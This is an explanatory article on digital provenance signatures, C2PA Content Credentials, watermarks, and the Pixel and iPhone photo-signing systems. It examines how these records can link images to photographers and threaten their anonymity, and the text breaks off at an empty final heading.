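# Provenance signatures on digital communication and the surveillance concerns they raise

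## What is a provenance signature?

A provenance signature is a digital signature on a record of a piece of content's provenance, meaning what made it, when, and what changes it has gone through. A camera, an editing program, an AI system, a company or a person can produce one, and anyone who later receives the photo, recording or document can check it. Manufacturers and AI companies have adopted these signatures since about 2020, largely because software now produces pictures, voices and video that people struggle to tell from real ones. Civil-liberties and human-rights groups worry that the record may also lead to the person who made the content.

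### Signing and checking one message

Suppose Ana sends Ben the message *hello* and wants him to be able to check that it came from her and that nobody altered it on the way. Her software first computes a hash, a fixed-length string that depends on every bit of the message. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification for signatures, lists two properties expected of a hash function: it should be infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output, or to find two inputs that produce the same output. With SHA-256, a common choice, the hash of *hello* is 64 characters long and begins 2cf24dba. The hash of *Hello*, with a capital, begins 185f8db3, and the remaining characters differ just as much.

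Ana also has a key pair, two linked values that a program generates together. She signs with the private key, which she keeps secret, and publishes the public key so that anyone can use it to check her signatures. RSA, one of the three signature methods that NIST approves, uses powers and remainders for both signing and checking, which can be shown with small numbers.

Suppose Ana's public key is (33, 3), her private key is (33, 7), and the hash of *hello* is 4. To sign, her software raises 4 to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after division by 33. Since 4⁷ is 16,384, the remainder is 16, and 16 is the signature. She sends Ben *hello* and 16. Ben's software hashes the message and gets 4. It then raises the signature to the 3rd power, using the 3 from Ana's public key, and divides by 33. Since 16³ is 4,096, the remainder is 4. The two results match, so the signature is valid.

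Now somebody intercepts the message and changes the *h* to *H*. Ben's software hashes *Hello* and gets a different number, say 5. The signature still yields 4, and the check fails. The interceptor cannot cover this up with a fresh signature for 5, because that takes the private exponent, 7, which Ana never sent. (With a modulus of 33 anyone could work it out, since 33 is 3 × 11 and the private exponent follows from the factors. Real RSA moduli run to 600 digits or more, which nobody can feasibly factor with known methods and today's computers. Real schemes also pad the hash before signing it.)

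So far, Ben knows only that someone with the matching private key signed the message. He has no proof that it was Ana. NIST gives the example that anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. To link the key to Ana, an issuer called a certification authority checks her identity and then signs a certificate, which states that the public key belongs to her. Ben's software already has a list of trusted issuers and their public keys, so it can check the certificate in the same way as the message. Web browsers do this every time they open a secure site. Under NIST's definitions, the owner named in a certificate can also be an organisation, a device or a process.

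A valid signature also works as evidence for outsiders. Ben can show the message to a court or a newspaper, and Ana cannot easily deny that her key signed it. NIST calls this non-repudiation and treats it as a service to the recipient. But it can put a confidential source at risk, so some private messengers aim for deniability instead. This means Ben can be sure who sent the message but cannot prove it to anyone else.

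### Metadata, watermarks and signed transmissions

Most signed photos today carry their signature in metadata, which is data stored in the file alongside the picture. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. Its record, called a Content Credential or manifest, contains statements about how the file came to be, known as assertions, and a hash of the file's content. C2PA's *Content Credentials Explained* (2025) describes this hash as mandatory in every manifest because it ties the record to one particular file. The camera or program then signs the record. Any later change can be detected, because an altered picture no longer matches the hash and an altered record fails the signature check. Older metadata lacks this protection, so anyone can change the date in an ordinary photo file without leaving a trace.

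A watermark is embedded in the content itself. An encoder shifts pixel values or sound samples by amounts too small to notice, and a detector looks for the resulting pattern. A zero-bit watermark shows only that the mark is there, while a multi-bit watermark also carries a message. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, notes that most watermarks carry at least a reference number that a service can use to look up a fuller record. A watermark on its own involves no digital signature. Its detector can err because the signal is noisy, and forgers can add marks to files that should not have them.

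Mail providers and phone companies instead sign the act of sending. NIST's standard covers both transmitted and stored data and lists email first among its uses. A mail provider's server can sign an outgoing message, and a phone company can sign an attestation, a statement vouching for the caller's right to use a number. The receiving network checks the signature, which shows which domain or company takes responsibility for the message or call, but not where an attached photo came from.

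The techniques differ most in what remains after ordinary handling of a file:

| | Exact copy | Editing, resizing or uploading | Screenshot or re-recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Survives | Often lost or broken, unless the editing tool writes a new signed record | Lost |
| Watermark | Survives | Often survives | Often survives |
| Signature on an email or call | Survives in a complete saved email; a recording of a call does not contain it | Breaks if the signed part changes | Lost |

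OpenAI marks its images with both a Content Credential and SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, because metadata is fragile, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The credential holds more detail and the watermark lasts longer, but neither is permanent. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed robust watermarks almost completely with little loss of quality. When OpenAI's public checking tool finds neither signal, the result is inconclusive.

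C2PA also allows a watermark and a Content Credential to be used together. The watermark can hold an identifier that leads to a copy of the credential in an online repository, so if a social network strips the record from a photo, anyone with the right detector can find it again. This helps newspapers whose pictures keep losing their credits, but a photographer who removed the metadata on purpose may not want it recovered. The companies that run the repositories set their own privacy policies.

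### What the signer vouches for

A valid signature is evidence that the data have not changed since signing. Anything else it shows depends on whose key was used. As Sidnam-Mauch, Ivancsics and colleagues write in *Usable Cryptographic Provenance*, a digital signature by itself guarantees only that a particular key signed the content. Connecting that key to someone in the real world requires a separate system, such as certificates.

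If an editing program signs a photo of a street demonstration, a checker learns which tool handled the file and what edits that tool recorded. If the camera signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip, the checker has evidence of the device, or at least the make, but not of who was holding it. If a newspaper signs it under its own name before publication, readers know that the organisation stands behind this version. The signature ties the photo to a person only if its certificate or an added statement names that person. According to C2PA's explainer, the core standard does not cover human or organisational identity, but extensions can add it. The best known is the identity assertion, an optional statement defined by the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG).

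The device and the person are separate in principle, but purchase records can link them. If a key is unique to one camera, a warranty register that lists the camera's buyer would connect the key to a name, even though the key itself contains none.

### A valid signature on a false picture

C2PA, which designed the standard, states in its explainer that provenance information alone cannot establish whether content is "true, accurate or factual". *Attempts at a Technological Solution to Disinformation* (Gillmor and Stanley, 2024), written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes how a fake video could get a valid signature. Someone plays the video on a good monitor and records the screen with a signing camera. The camera signs what its sensor received, so every check succeeds even though the scene never took place. Gillmor and Stanley add that a forger could also feed a camera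 false GPS signals so that it signs the wrong location.

Manufacturers have ways to detect a photo taken of a monitor. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, for example, checks that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat screen. Such measures make staging harder, but a genuine photo with a false caption would still pass.

An accurate signature can also discredit a real photograph. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a real news photo, uses an AI tool to retouch a trivial detail and lets the tool sign the result. The signature correctly records that AI modified part of the image, but a poorly designed viewer program then labels the whole picture as AI-made. They propose that the program show where the picture was edited and what the original looked like. In both cases the cryptography works as intended, but people still have to judge the signer and the circumstances.

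### Two photos, one key

Two photographs appear online without a name attached. One, from March, shows police beating a demonstrator. The other, from June, shows a birthday cake on a kitchen table. Both carry signatures that verify against the same public key.

*Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) supplies the usual vocabulary for this situation. The photographer has anonymity as long as an observer cannot pick her out from a set of other people, called the anonymity set. Linkability is the possibility of telling that two items came from the same source, even an unnamed one; the paper defines its opposite, unlinkability. If only one camera holds the private key, the March and June photos are linkable even if nobody knows whose camera it is. The photographer has pseudonymity because she acts under a stable identifier, here the public key,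 that is not publicly tied to her legal name. *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms* (1981), by the cryptographer David Chaum, had already defined a digital pseudonym as a public key for checking the signatures of an anonymous holder, and proposed rosters of such pseudonyms for uses like anonymous voting.

A pseudonym lets a photographer build a reputation without giving her name, because editors can see that her new pictures come from the same source as earlier ones that proved reliable. But if the birthday cake photo turns up on a family's social media page, the police photo and everything else signed with that key have a likely author. Chaum's *Security without Identification* (1985) described the same problem with payments and official records. If a person shows the number 845 to every organisation, the organisations can combine all the transactions into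 a dossier. Chaum proposed using a different pseudonym with each organisation. Similarly, cameras could change keys often, or many cameras could share one. If 10,000 cameras sign with the same key, a match shows only that the picture came from one of them.

### From activist apps to the iPhone

Signing cameras began as a tool for people who documented abuses. Around 2011 the human-rights group WITNESS and the Guardian Project started to build apps for trustworthy capture, because people kept dismissing real footage from Syria and elsewhere as fake. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) recalls that he and his WITNESS colleagues pressed the large technology companies, including Apple in 2016 and 2017, to put a trustworthy capture mode on every camera, but were too early. News organisations then took up the idea. Sidnam-Mauch and colleagues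 list several projects, including Project Origin, which brought together the BBC, the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation, the New York Times and Microsoft, and the Content Authenticity Initiative of Adobe, Twitter and the New York Times. According to the timeline in *Content Credentials & the C2PA* (Parsons and Rosenthol, 2024), the Initiative's first steps were a meeting of 50 organisations in San Jose in 2020 and a white paper. C2PA followed in 2021, under the Linux Foundation, and published the first version of its standard in 2022.

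The Microsoft prototype that fed into C2PA was meant to certify real news reports on their way to readers, but with the rise of generative AI, companies began to use the standard to disclose synthetic images as well. OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to images from its DALL·E 3 model in 2024. In 2026 it added SynthID watermarks to images in May and to audio in July, and in October it extended its provenance work to text in the European Union. Leica, Nikon and Canon have released cameras that sign their images, and Google's Pixel 10 phone does the same. C2PA had more than 300 members by September 2025. In September 2026 Apple introduced its own system, Reference Image, an opt-in mode on the iPhone 18 Pro in which the camera sensor signs what it captures.

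### The question in dispute

Supporters present provenance signatures as proof about content. C2PA's explainer describes the system as opt-in and lists respect for privacy among its principles. Gregory, who worked on C2PA's assessment of possible harms, credits Apple with a design that does not link trust in an image to identity. In *Apple Reference Image*, Apple (2026) argues that methods based on C2PA can endanger photographers by tying an image to a particular device or individual.

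Critics have different fears about who gains control. Gillmor and Stanley worry that only a few large companies' tools might be able to produce "trusted" edits. Somebody with a recording of police violence might then have to edit it on a company's servers, and the police could obtain it from the company before she is ready to publish. Mike Masnick, of the technology site Techdirt, retold a hypothetical scenario from a WITNESS report in August 2026. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it, and she enters her name, email address and country when she installs it. Later she captures evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. The provenance system might reveal who she is, even though she has used no AI.

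A newspaper that signs its own photographs has chosen to be identified, but the filmmaker did not make that choice for this footage. In cases like hers, supporters and critics disagree about when proof about content becomes a check on people.

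## What does a Content Credential reveal about the person behind a file?

A Content Credential does not have to name anyone, but it can still help identify a person through the place and time it contains, the certificate that comes with every signature, or a name someone adds with an extension. Anyone who has the file can read the whole credential, including details that a website's label leaves out, unless a tool has encrypted part of it.

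### The parts of a credential

Suppose Mara, a freelance photographer, takes a picture of a demonstration with a camera that supports the standard. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the technical specification, sets out what the camera must write. (Version 2.4 was current by July 2026, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a short guide for organisations that want to adopt the standard.)

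The camera begins with the assertions. A standard credential needs at least two: a hash of the photo, which C2PA calls a hard binding, and a list of actions. Here the list has a single entry, "created", with a note that the picture is a digital capture and not, say, the output of an AI model. Other assertions depend on the manufacturer and on Mara's settings. In the specification's example of a photograph, the camera also stores a thumbnail, camera details and the GPS position.

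The camera then writes the claim, a short document that lists each assertion's label and hash. The claim must also name the device or program that produced it, and may include a version number and operating system. Finally, the camera signs the claim. This one signature protects the assertions and the photo as well as the claim, because the claim contains each assertion's hash and one of the assertions contains the photo's hash.

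C2PA calls assertions "created" if the signer vouches for them and "gathered" if the signer only passes them on. Anything a person types in, such as a credit line, counts as gathered. A person could therefore enter someone else's name in the credit line, and the file would still have a valid signature even though nobody had checked the name.

If possible, the camera should also get a time stamp from an outside authority, because without one the credential stops being valid when the certificate expires. The camera sends the authority a hash and receives a signed statement that its signature existed at that moment. If the certificate's issuer runs an online status service, the camera should also check whether the certificate is still valid and store the reply. Neither the authority nor the issuer sees the photo, but like any online service, they can see the network address behind the request,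 and the issuer learns which certificate is in use.

### From the camera to the newspaper

Mara opens the photo in an editing program, crops out a bystander and exports the result. The program leaves the camera's credential unchanged and writes a second one, which records that the program opened an existing file and cropped it. The new credential lists the original photo as an ingredient, C2PA's term for an earlier file that went into the current one. Clips in a video and the prompt a user gave to an AI model can also be ingredients.

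The program should then copy the camera's credential into the new file so that readers can follow the photo's history. If the camera stored a thumbnail, the program copies that too. The new file may therefore still contain a small picture of the bystander Mara cropped out.

A newspaper buys the photo, resizes it and publishes it with a third credential. The newspaper can keep the earlier records, remove parts of them or replace them. In its guidance for developers, C2PA generally advises against replacement but accepts that a publisher may want to drop all capture and editing details and leave only its own publishing information.

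| | Always recorded | Optional, or up to the tool | What company records could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Hash of the photo, "created" action, name of the device or its software, certificate | GPS position, camera and lens details, thumbnail, trusted time stamp | The buyer, if the certificate is unique to one camera |
| Editing program | New hash, "opened" action, name of the program, certificate | Individual edits, operating system, thumbnails, the photographer's identity | The account holder, payment details and sign-in addresses |
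| Newspaper | New hash, "opened" action, name of the publishing software, certificate | The newspaper's own identity, a credit line, the earlier credentials | Mara's contract, her bank details and the email with which she sent the photo |

Anyone with the file can read any information in it from the second and third columns, unless a tool has encrypted it. C2PA's developer guidance explains how a company can encrypt an assertion so that only people with the key can read it, and give it a label that hides what kind of information it contains. Learning the information in the last column requires access to a company's records, for example through a court order or a data breach.

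C2PA calls the standard opt-in, but the specification strongly encourages, and does not require, product makers to let creators and publishers decide whether certain data go into the record. An employer may also make that decision. The deployment guidance tells organisations to ask vendors whether their tools apply credentials automatically, without relying on individuals to enable a setting. That makes sense for a government press office that wants to mark all its AI images, but it means the system is no longer opt-in for the office's staff.

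### Certificates and the trust list

C2PA requires every signature to include its certificate and the certificates of any intermediate issuers. The checker's software already has the root certificate, which is at the top of the chain. In Mara's case, the manufacturer's issuing office might have signed the camera's certificate, and a root authority on the C2PA Trust List might have signed the office's certificate. C2PA maintains this list for authorities that issue certificates to hardware and software.

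The checker's program can return one of three results. A credential is well-formed if it follows the rules of the format. It is valid if the signature also verifies and was made while the certificate was in force. It is trusted if the certificate also leads back to a root the program accepts. A small human-rights group could write its own camera app and sign photos with its own certificate, but the photos would be valid and not trusted until the group obtained a certificate from an accepted issuer.

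The specification allows some ways around the central list. Checking programs should let users add other lists, and they may offer a private address book of individual certificates. An editor who has met Mara could add her certificate to the address book and recognise her work, with no authority involved and no legal name in the file. But this only helps people who already know each other. A reader who comes across the photo online will see whatever the default settings produce.

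A tool must pass C2PA's conformance programme to join the public list of conforming products. The programme, which opened in June 2025, checks that the tool implements the standard correctly and meets security requirements. By 14 May 2026, C2PA had approved 54 products from 31 companies, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. C2PA advises organisations to treat files with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". That advice applies to many genuine pictures, because social networks often strip metadata and most existing cameras never wrote credentials. People may also take a photographer's picture less seriously if she removes its credential for her own safety.

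### Many files, one certificate

Because every signature comes with its certificate, an analyst can easily find many matches like the one between the police photo and the birthday cake. Suppose the manufacturer gave Mara's camera a unique certificate. An analyst downloads half a million pictures from news sites and social media and sorts them by certificate. Her camera's certificate appears on 41 of them, including one on the web page where she advertises as a wedding photographer. The analyst now has a likely author for the other 40 without breaking any encryption or asking the manufacturer for anything.

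The case is hypothetical, but it would require only ordinary software and files that are already public. Editing does not reliably break the link, since programs are supposed to carry the camera's credential forward. Time does not reliably break it either, because a credential with a trusted time stamp can stay valid indefinitely.

If an AI company signs every picture on its servers with the same certificate, a matching certificate identifies the company but not the customer, although the company may still have logs of which account requested which picture. Camera and phone makers differ in how many devices share a certificate, and that number matters more for Mara's privacy than whether her name appears in an assertion.

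C2PA also gives each credential a long random code. The code contains no personal information, but it can be used to tell copies apart. If a company exported an internal report separately for each of 20 employees and kept a list of which code went to whom, it could identify whose copy had leaked, provided the credential was still intact.

### How names left the core standard and came back

In 2023, the C2PA specification still allowed a file to include digital credentials of the individuals who had helped to create its assertions. Version 2.0, from January 2024, removed these credentials and the field for people in the list of actions. C2PA's version history describes this as a "philosophical change", after which the signer was a piece of hardware or software.

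*Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a review for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, explains why the core standard dropped names. C2PA's designers wanted to avoid exposing creators who are at risk, and to separate how a file was made from who made it. But many of the standard's users care most about who made it. Artists want credit and control over their work, and some news organisations regard their own name as the most important signal in the record. CAWG, the working group behind the identity assertion, formed a month after the names were removed, partly so that they could be recorded outside the core standard.

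Under CAWG's *Identity Assertion* (2024), the maker of the camera or program still signs the claim. An identity assertion in the same credential lets a person or organisation prove that they control a digital identity and state their role in making the file. A newspaper can use it to put its name to a photo, and Mara can use it to be credited as the photographer.

The system may use a middleman called an identity claims aggregator. Mara signs up with one and proves, for example, that she controls a social media account and that the name on her driving licence is hers. The aggregator checks each proof and keeps the results or a way to retrieve them. When she later exports a photo from a program that supports the system, the aggregator issues a new credential for that file, listing her verified identities and the time of verification. According to the World Privacy Forum, the list can include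 names from government documents, membership of a professional organisation, social media accounts and cryptocurrency wallets.

Mara could stay pseudonymous to her readers by using only her social media handle, although the handle would link her photos to one another, just as a certificate does. If she attaches both the handle and her legal name to even one file, anyone with that file can connect the two. The aggregator knows more than her readers do, because it issues a credential for each file and could record everything she signs, including pictures she never publishes.

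The identity assertion is still optional, and CAWG is formally separate from C2PA, but in practice their code is distributed together. In May 2025 the Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe helped to found, merged CAWG's identity code into its main open-source C2PA library. A developer who adopts the library for its device signatures now also gets the code for attaching names. CAWG has since released version 1.2 of its specification, and the Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* attributes the release to demand from artists, journalists and filmmakers, among others. The technical standard does not prevent a distributor or an employer from asking people to use the identity assertion.

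### What redaction can remove

Before publication, Mara asks the newspaper to remove the GPS position. C2PA calls this redaction. The newspaper's program deletes the assertion containing the position from the camera's credential, or overwrites it with zeros, and records the removal in its own new claim. The camera's signature is still valid because it covers the camera's claim, which has not changed. That claim still contains the hash of the missing assertion, and anyone checking the file can see from the newspaper's claim why there is nothing left to compare the hash with.

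The label of a redacted assertion stays in the file by design, so readers can tell whether the newspaper removed metadata or a thumbnail and decide whether that was acceptable. The newspaper cannot redact the list of actions, which C2PA considers essential to the file's history, or the hash of the content. If the list shows that Mara cropped the picture at a certain time, redaction cannot hide that.

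The certificate stays too, because it belongs to the signature and is not an assertion. To remove the camera's certificate, the newspaper has to remove the camera's entire credential, which the specification allows in a chain of three credentials. The newspaper's program redacts the assertion in which the editing program listed the original photo as an ingredient. If nothing else in the file refers to the camera's credential, the newspaper's program must then delete that credential as well. The editing program's certificate remains, and if it is unique to Mara's computer, removing the camera's credential does little to protect her privacy.

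The position may also be stored twice. Cameras have long written it into a photo's ordinary metadata, and C2PA recommends copying such data into an assertion so that the signer can vouch for it. Redacting the assertion leaves the older copy in the file. If the hard binding covers the ordinary metadata, as C2PA recommends where possible, the file no longer matches the hash once that metadata is deleted, so the newspaper's program has to write a new credential with a new hash.

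A deleted assertion can sometimes be recovered from the hash that remains. If the assertion gave a location, someone who knows the rest of its contents can try one position after another until the hash matches. A city ten kilometres square contains 100 million points spaced one metre apart, which an ordinary computer can test in minutes. The specification allows, but does not require, the camera to add 16 or 32 random bytes to an assertion before computing the hash. This makes guessing hopeless, as long as the random bytes are deleted with the rest of the assertion.

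Redaction only affects the new file. Copies that Mara sent out earlier still contain the position, and so does any copy of the original credential in an online repository. She can strip the whole credential or take a screenshot, but then readers lose the evidence that the picture came from a camera.

### Looking up a lost credential

A repository can find the stored copy of a stripped credential by fingerprint as well as by watermark. A fingerprint is a value computed from the visible content so that a resized or recompressed copy gives a similar result. Music-recognition apps identify songs in much the same way. C2PA calls both watermarks and fingerprints soft bindings.

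C2PA illustrates the lookup with a news reader called Charlie. A news publisher has put a photo online and stored its credentials in a repository that several news organisations share. Charlie finds a smaller copy on social media, with no credential. He right-clicks on it, and a browser plug-in computes the soft binding and sends it to the lookup service. The service returns a web page of matching pictures. Charlie picks out the right one by eye and reads its credential.

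A watermark gives a more definite answer than a fingerprint because its identifier points to one particular record. With Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API*, for example, a program extracts the identifier from the picture and retrieves the matching record numbers from Adobe's repository. Fingerprints can produce close but incorrect matches, so C2PA wants a person to check the result. It also suggests combining the two methods, since a forger could copy a watermark from one picture onto another. If the picture's fingerprint does not match the one in the retrieved record, the watermark may have been copied.

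Looking up a file's fingerprint can expose fraud as well as restore credits. In another of C2PA's examples, a forger takes a several-year-old video of civil unrest, replaces its credential with his own and presents it as recent. A news producer looks up the video's fingerprint and finds the original record, which has an earlier time stamp.

Looking up a credential in a repository can reveal more about the user than checking one inside the file. A program with a stored trust list can check an embedded credential offline, without informing anyone else. A lookup sends the soft binding to the repository, whose operator can then identify the picture if the repository holds a match. Like any web server, the repository also receives the network address and the time, and it may receive a name if the plug-in requires an account. The operator of a news picture repository could see, for instance, that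 someone on a ministry's network had looked up the same leaked photo six times in an hour. C2PA's lookup system can also query many repositories at once, which increases the number of companies that might keep a record.

The same thing can happen without a watermark. Some files link to their credential instead of containing it, and C2PA recommends this when the credential is too large to embed or the file must not change. When a reader's program fetches the credential, whoever controls the web address can see the request. If that is the person who made the file, they learn that somebody has opened and checked it, much as the sender of a marketing email learns from a hidden image that the recipient has read it.

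C2PA's guidance treats storing records in a repository as something creators opt into when they publish, and recommends that repository operators let creators remove records or choose which ones the public can search. Mara could keep a detailed record for her own archive and release a redacted one. But the guidance is not binding on companies.

### The World Privacy Forum review

The review by Kaye and Dixon, published in September 2025, is the most detailed examination of C2PA from a privacy organisation. From October 2023 to June 2025, they read the specifications, developer documents and academic papers, followed public discussions among developers, and interviewed people who had helped build the system or had used it. They concluded that C2PA bears on privacy, identity and the measurement of trust.

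The World Privacy Forum found that names remained in the wider system after they were removed from the core standard. CAWG's assertions can draw on commercial and government identity services. One product for media creators already attached identity information to files using a social network's verification system. A design program let users add a cryptocurrency wallet address to the record, which others can use to trace a person's payments.

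The review's main point about data flows is that C2PA does much more than produce labels. A label shows a reader a few lines, while the companies that store, process or distribute a file can read the full record by machine. According to the review, every participant in the chain is meant to have access to all of it, apart from redacted parts. This is broadly true of the format, except that C2PA allows assertions to be encrypted. One example in the review is a large content delivery network, a company that keeps copies of websites' files around the world for faster access, which automatically stored the images it had converted together with their C2PA data. The review also notes that C2PA has no central database and that few outside repositories existed at the time. Anyone who wanted an overview of one photographer's work would have to gather it from many places, or from one company with a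 large share of the traffic.

Much of the evidence for possible harm comes from C2PA itself. In its assessment of potential harms, which the review quotes at length, C2PA considers a country that issues digital certificates to all citizens. If the law there required journalists to attach their identity to what they post, the authorities could use those certificates to suppress speech or persecute reporters. C2PA also concedes that a program can comply with the specification and still sell its users' information. An election specialist who had tested the technology on an observation mission told the reviewers that wider use would increase "the threat of persecution through metadata".

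These are predictions. The review establishes what the design permits and what people close to it worry about, but it does not document anyone whom a Content Credential has exposed. It also did not examine the conformance programme, which opened as the research was ending. C2PA's most substantial response to the identity problem, the removal of people from version 2.0, came well before the review. Kaye and Dixon credit that decision, but argue that real products could still override the privacy guidance. The documents support their argument, because C2PA only recommends or permits control over the data, limits on public searches and random bytes to guard against guessing, so a company can leave them out.

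### Credentials in plain text

Until recently, Content Credentials covered files such as photos, videos and PDFs. Version 2.3 of the standard, which C2PA announced in early 2026, extends them to plain text documents. Plain text is difficult to support because it consists entirely of characters, with no separate place for metadata.

C2PA embeds credentials in text using variation selectors, a group of invisible characters in Unicode, the international standard for text. These characters normally select between two forms of the preceding symbol, such as a coloured and a black-and-white heart. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so a program can write an entire credential as a run of them. As with a photo, a hash ties the credential to the visible content.

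In principle, such a text can carry its credential anywhere that accepts Unicode, including a forum post or a chat message. If Ana writes a statement in a program that signs it and pastes it into a message to Ben, the hidden characters may go with it. If they do, anyone to whom Ben forwards the complete text can verify which program signed it and, if Ana added an identity assertion, that she endorsed it. A messenger that offers deniability would not protect her in that case, because the proof is in the text itself.

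A signature with its certificates takes up thousands of bytes, so a one-line message could contain far more hidden characters than visible ones, and an app with a length limit might reject it. Apps may also delete the hidden characters, and anyone can remove them by retyping the text. The specification gives software makers a way to sign plain text but does not require any messaging service to do so. Ana's exposure depends on whether the programs she writes in start to sign text by default, and on whose certificate they use.

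## Can a camera sign a photo without identifying the photographer?

A camera can sign a photo without publicly revealing who took it or which device was used. Google's Pixel 10 does this by using a new key and certificate for each picture. With the iPhone 18 Pro, Apple, rather than the phone, signs the finished image. Both manufacturers handle information that could lead back to the phone, so whether a photographer is anonymous to the company depends partly on what the company records.

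### One certificate per camera

The simplest design gives each camera one key and one certificate for life. Mara's camera worked this way when the analyst found 41 photos with the same certificate. The design has practical advantages. The camera can sign without a network connection, and if a thief extracts the key, the issuer can revoke one certificate to warn people about every photo that carries it.

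But it also exposes the photographer to anyone who gets hold of the camera. Suppose the police suspect Mara of taking an anonymous photo of an officer. They seize her camera, take a picture of a wall and compare the two certificates. A match is strong evidence that the anonymous photo came from her camera, even if she has wiped the memory card. Without the camera, the police could ask the manufacturer for its warranty records.

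### One certificate per photo

The Pixel 10 uses each signing key for only one image because Google considers reusing keys a significant privacy risk (Lynch and Hanna, 2025, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*).

The phone creates the key pair inside its Titan M2 security chip, which is built to stop anyone from extracting the private key. The phone sends Google a certificate request with an attestation from its hardware. The attestation lets Google check that the phone is genuine, that it started up with an approved version of Android, that a registered app asked for the key, and how recent the phone's security updates are. Google then issues a certificate for the public key. The phone signs only one photo with each private key.

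A Pixel phone signs each photo with a different key, and each key has its own certificate. If someone photographs the police on Monday and a birthday cake on Tuesday, the two files share only the fact that Google issued both certificates. An analyst who sorted a large collection of Pixel photos by certificate would find no two with the same one.

To prevent fraud, Google could have made users log in before it issued certificates. Lynch and Hanna rejected this because it would have created a record on Google's servers linking people to their certificates. Attestation lets Google check the device without asking for an account, but its servers still receive the network address behind each request. If Google stored that address next to the certificate, an investigator could take the certificate from an anonymous photo, get the address from Google and the subscriber's name from the internet provider.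 Lynch and Hanna say that Google has a strict policy against logging such information.

The Pixel also makes its own time stamps, so no outside service has to learn that someone has just taken a picture. It uses a protected clock, separate from the one the user can change, that synchronises when the phone is online and keeps running offline as long as the phone stays on. But the phone also signs each time stamp, and if each phone used one key for all its time stamps, that key would link the photos just as a reused camera key would. Lynch and Hanna do not say which key signs the time stamps.

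Pixel Camera attaches a Content Credential to every JPEG photo it takes. This helps keep photographers anonymous, because a signature does not suggest that the photographer wanted proof, and the photographer could be anyone who uses that model of phone.

Lynch and Hanna's claim that it is "cryptographically impossible" to link the images is true only of linking them through their keys. Under any signature scheme, two photos can still be linked if they show the same kitchen or contain the same GPS position. Every camera sensor also has slight variations from pixel to pixel, which forensic analysts can use to match pictures to a camera.

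### Apple's digital negative

Apple's Reference Image starts with a permanent device key and hides it later. According to Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, each camera sensor generates its own key pair when the factory first switches it on and never releases the private key. Apple certifies the public key. A factory record links each sensor to the security chip in the same phone.

The feature works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, and the photographer has to choose Reference mode. The sensor then restarts in a state where its firmware cannot change the pixel data, and it signs the data immediately after capture. Other cameras typically sign a picture after software has processed it, so an attacker who controls the operating system could replace the picture before it is signed. On the iPhone, the sensor signs the pixels before the operating system receives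 them. The Secure Enclave, the phone's security chip, signs the few details that come from elsewhere, such as focal length and digital zoom.

Apple establishes the capture time with signed timestamps from its servers instead of the phone's clock. The phone regularly fetches a timestamp, on average every 15 minutes worldwide, and keeps the latest one. The sensor signs this timestamp together with the pixels, so the photo cannot be older than the timestamp. After the capture, the phone fetches a second timestamp, which sets the latest possible time. If Mara's phone fetched the first at 14:02 and the second at 14:10, she took the photo within those eight minutes.

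The interval grows when the phone has no signal. TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) explains that the phone can add the second timestamp later. If Mara loses her connection at 9:00, takes a photo at noon and reconnects at 18:00, the record proves only that she took it sometime in those nine hours. The Pixel's internal clock would give a more exact time, but people would have to trust it.

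Apple calls the resulting bundle of pixels, metadata, timestamps and signatures a secure digital negative. It stays on the phone until the photographer decides to make a reference image from it, and until then it can identify the device. A reader commenting on *Apple's Verified Photography System*, a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), quoted Apple's warning that a Reference mode photo shared too early may include the phone's serial number and the full frame, whatever zoom the photographer used. A bystander whom Mara zoomed in to exclude could therefore still be in the file.

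### Developing the negative in Apple's cloud

Mara has the negative "developed" to get a picture she can safely publish. Her phone uploads the negative to Private Cloud Compute, a group of Apple servers designed to process personal data without giving Apple's staff access to it. According to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026), which is based on a privacy notice in a test version of the software, the phone sends the raw image, the sensor's signatures, the range of possible capture times and the sensor's unique hardware identifiers.

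The servers check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same iPhone and that Apple has approved the software handling the image. They then turn the raw data into a normal JPEG by reconstructing the colours, adjusting the brightness and compressing the file. The photo also receives a unique ID.

Finally, Apple's signing service signs the result with two methods, RSA and ML-DSA. ML-DSA is designed to withstand quantum computers, so that people can still check the photo decades from now. Apple signs every reference image this way, whichever phone it came from. A newspaper reader who checks Mara's photo learns that an iPhone sensor captured it and roughly when, but does not see the sensor's own key.

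One of Apple's core requirements for the system is that an outside observer cannot tell whether any two reference images came from the same device. Schneier wrote that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone, but a commenter correctly pointed out that Apple claims the opposite.

Keeping the photographer anonymous does not protect the people in the picture. Mara has her normal photo, which she can edit, and the reference image, which shows what the sensor recorded. If she blurs a demonstrator's face in the normal photo but publishes the reference image as proof, readers can still see his face, so she has to choose between protecting him and giving readers the evidence.

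Once Mara has developed the negative, the phone moves it to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless she restores it. A whistleblower would want to erase it sooner, since anyone who seized the phone first might find a file linking the picture to it. But a photographer who expects a dispute over authorship might keep the negative, because the published image does not show whose phone took it.

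### Cancelling every photo from one sensor

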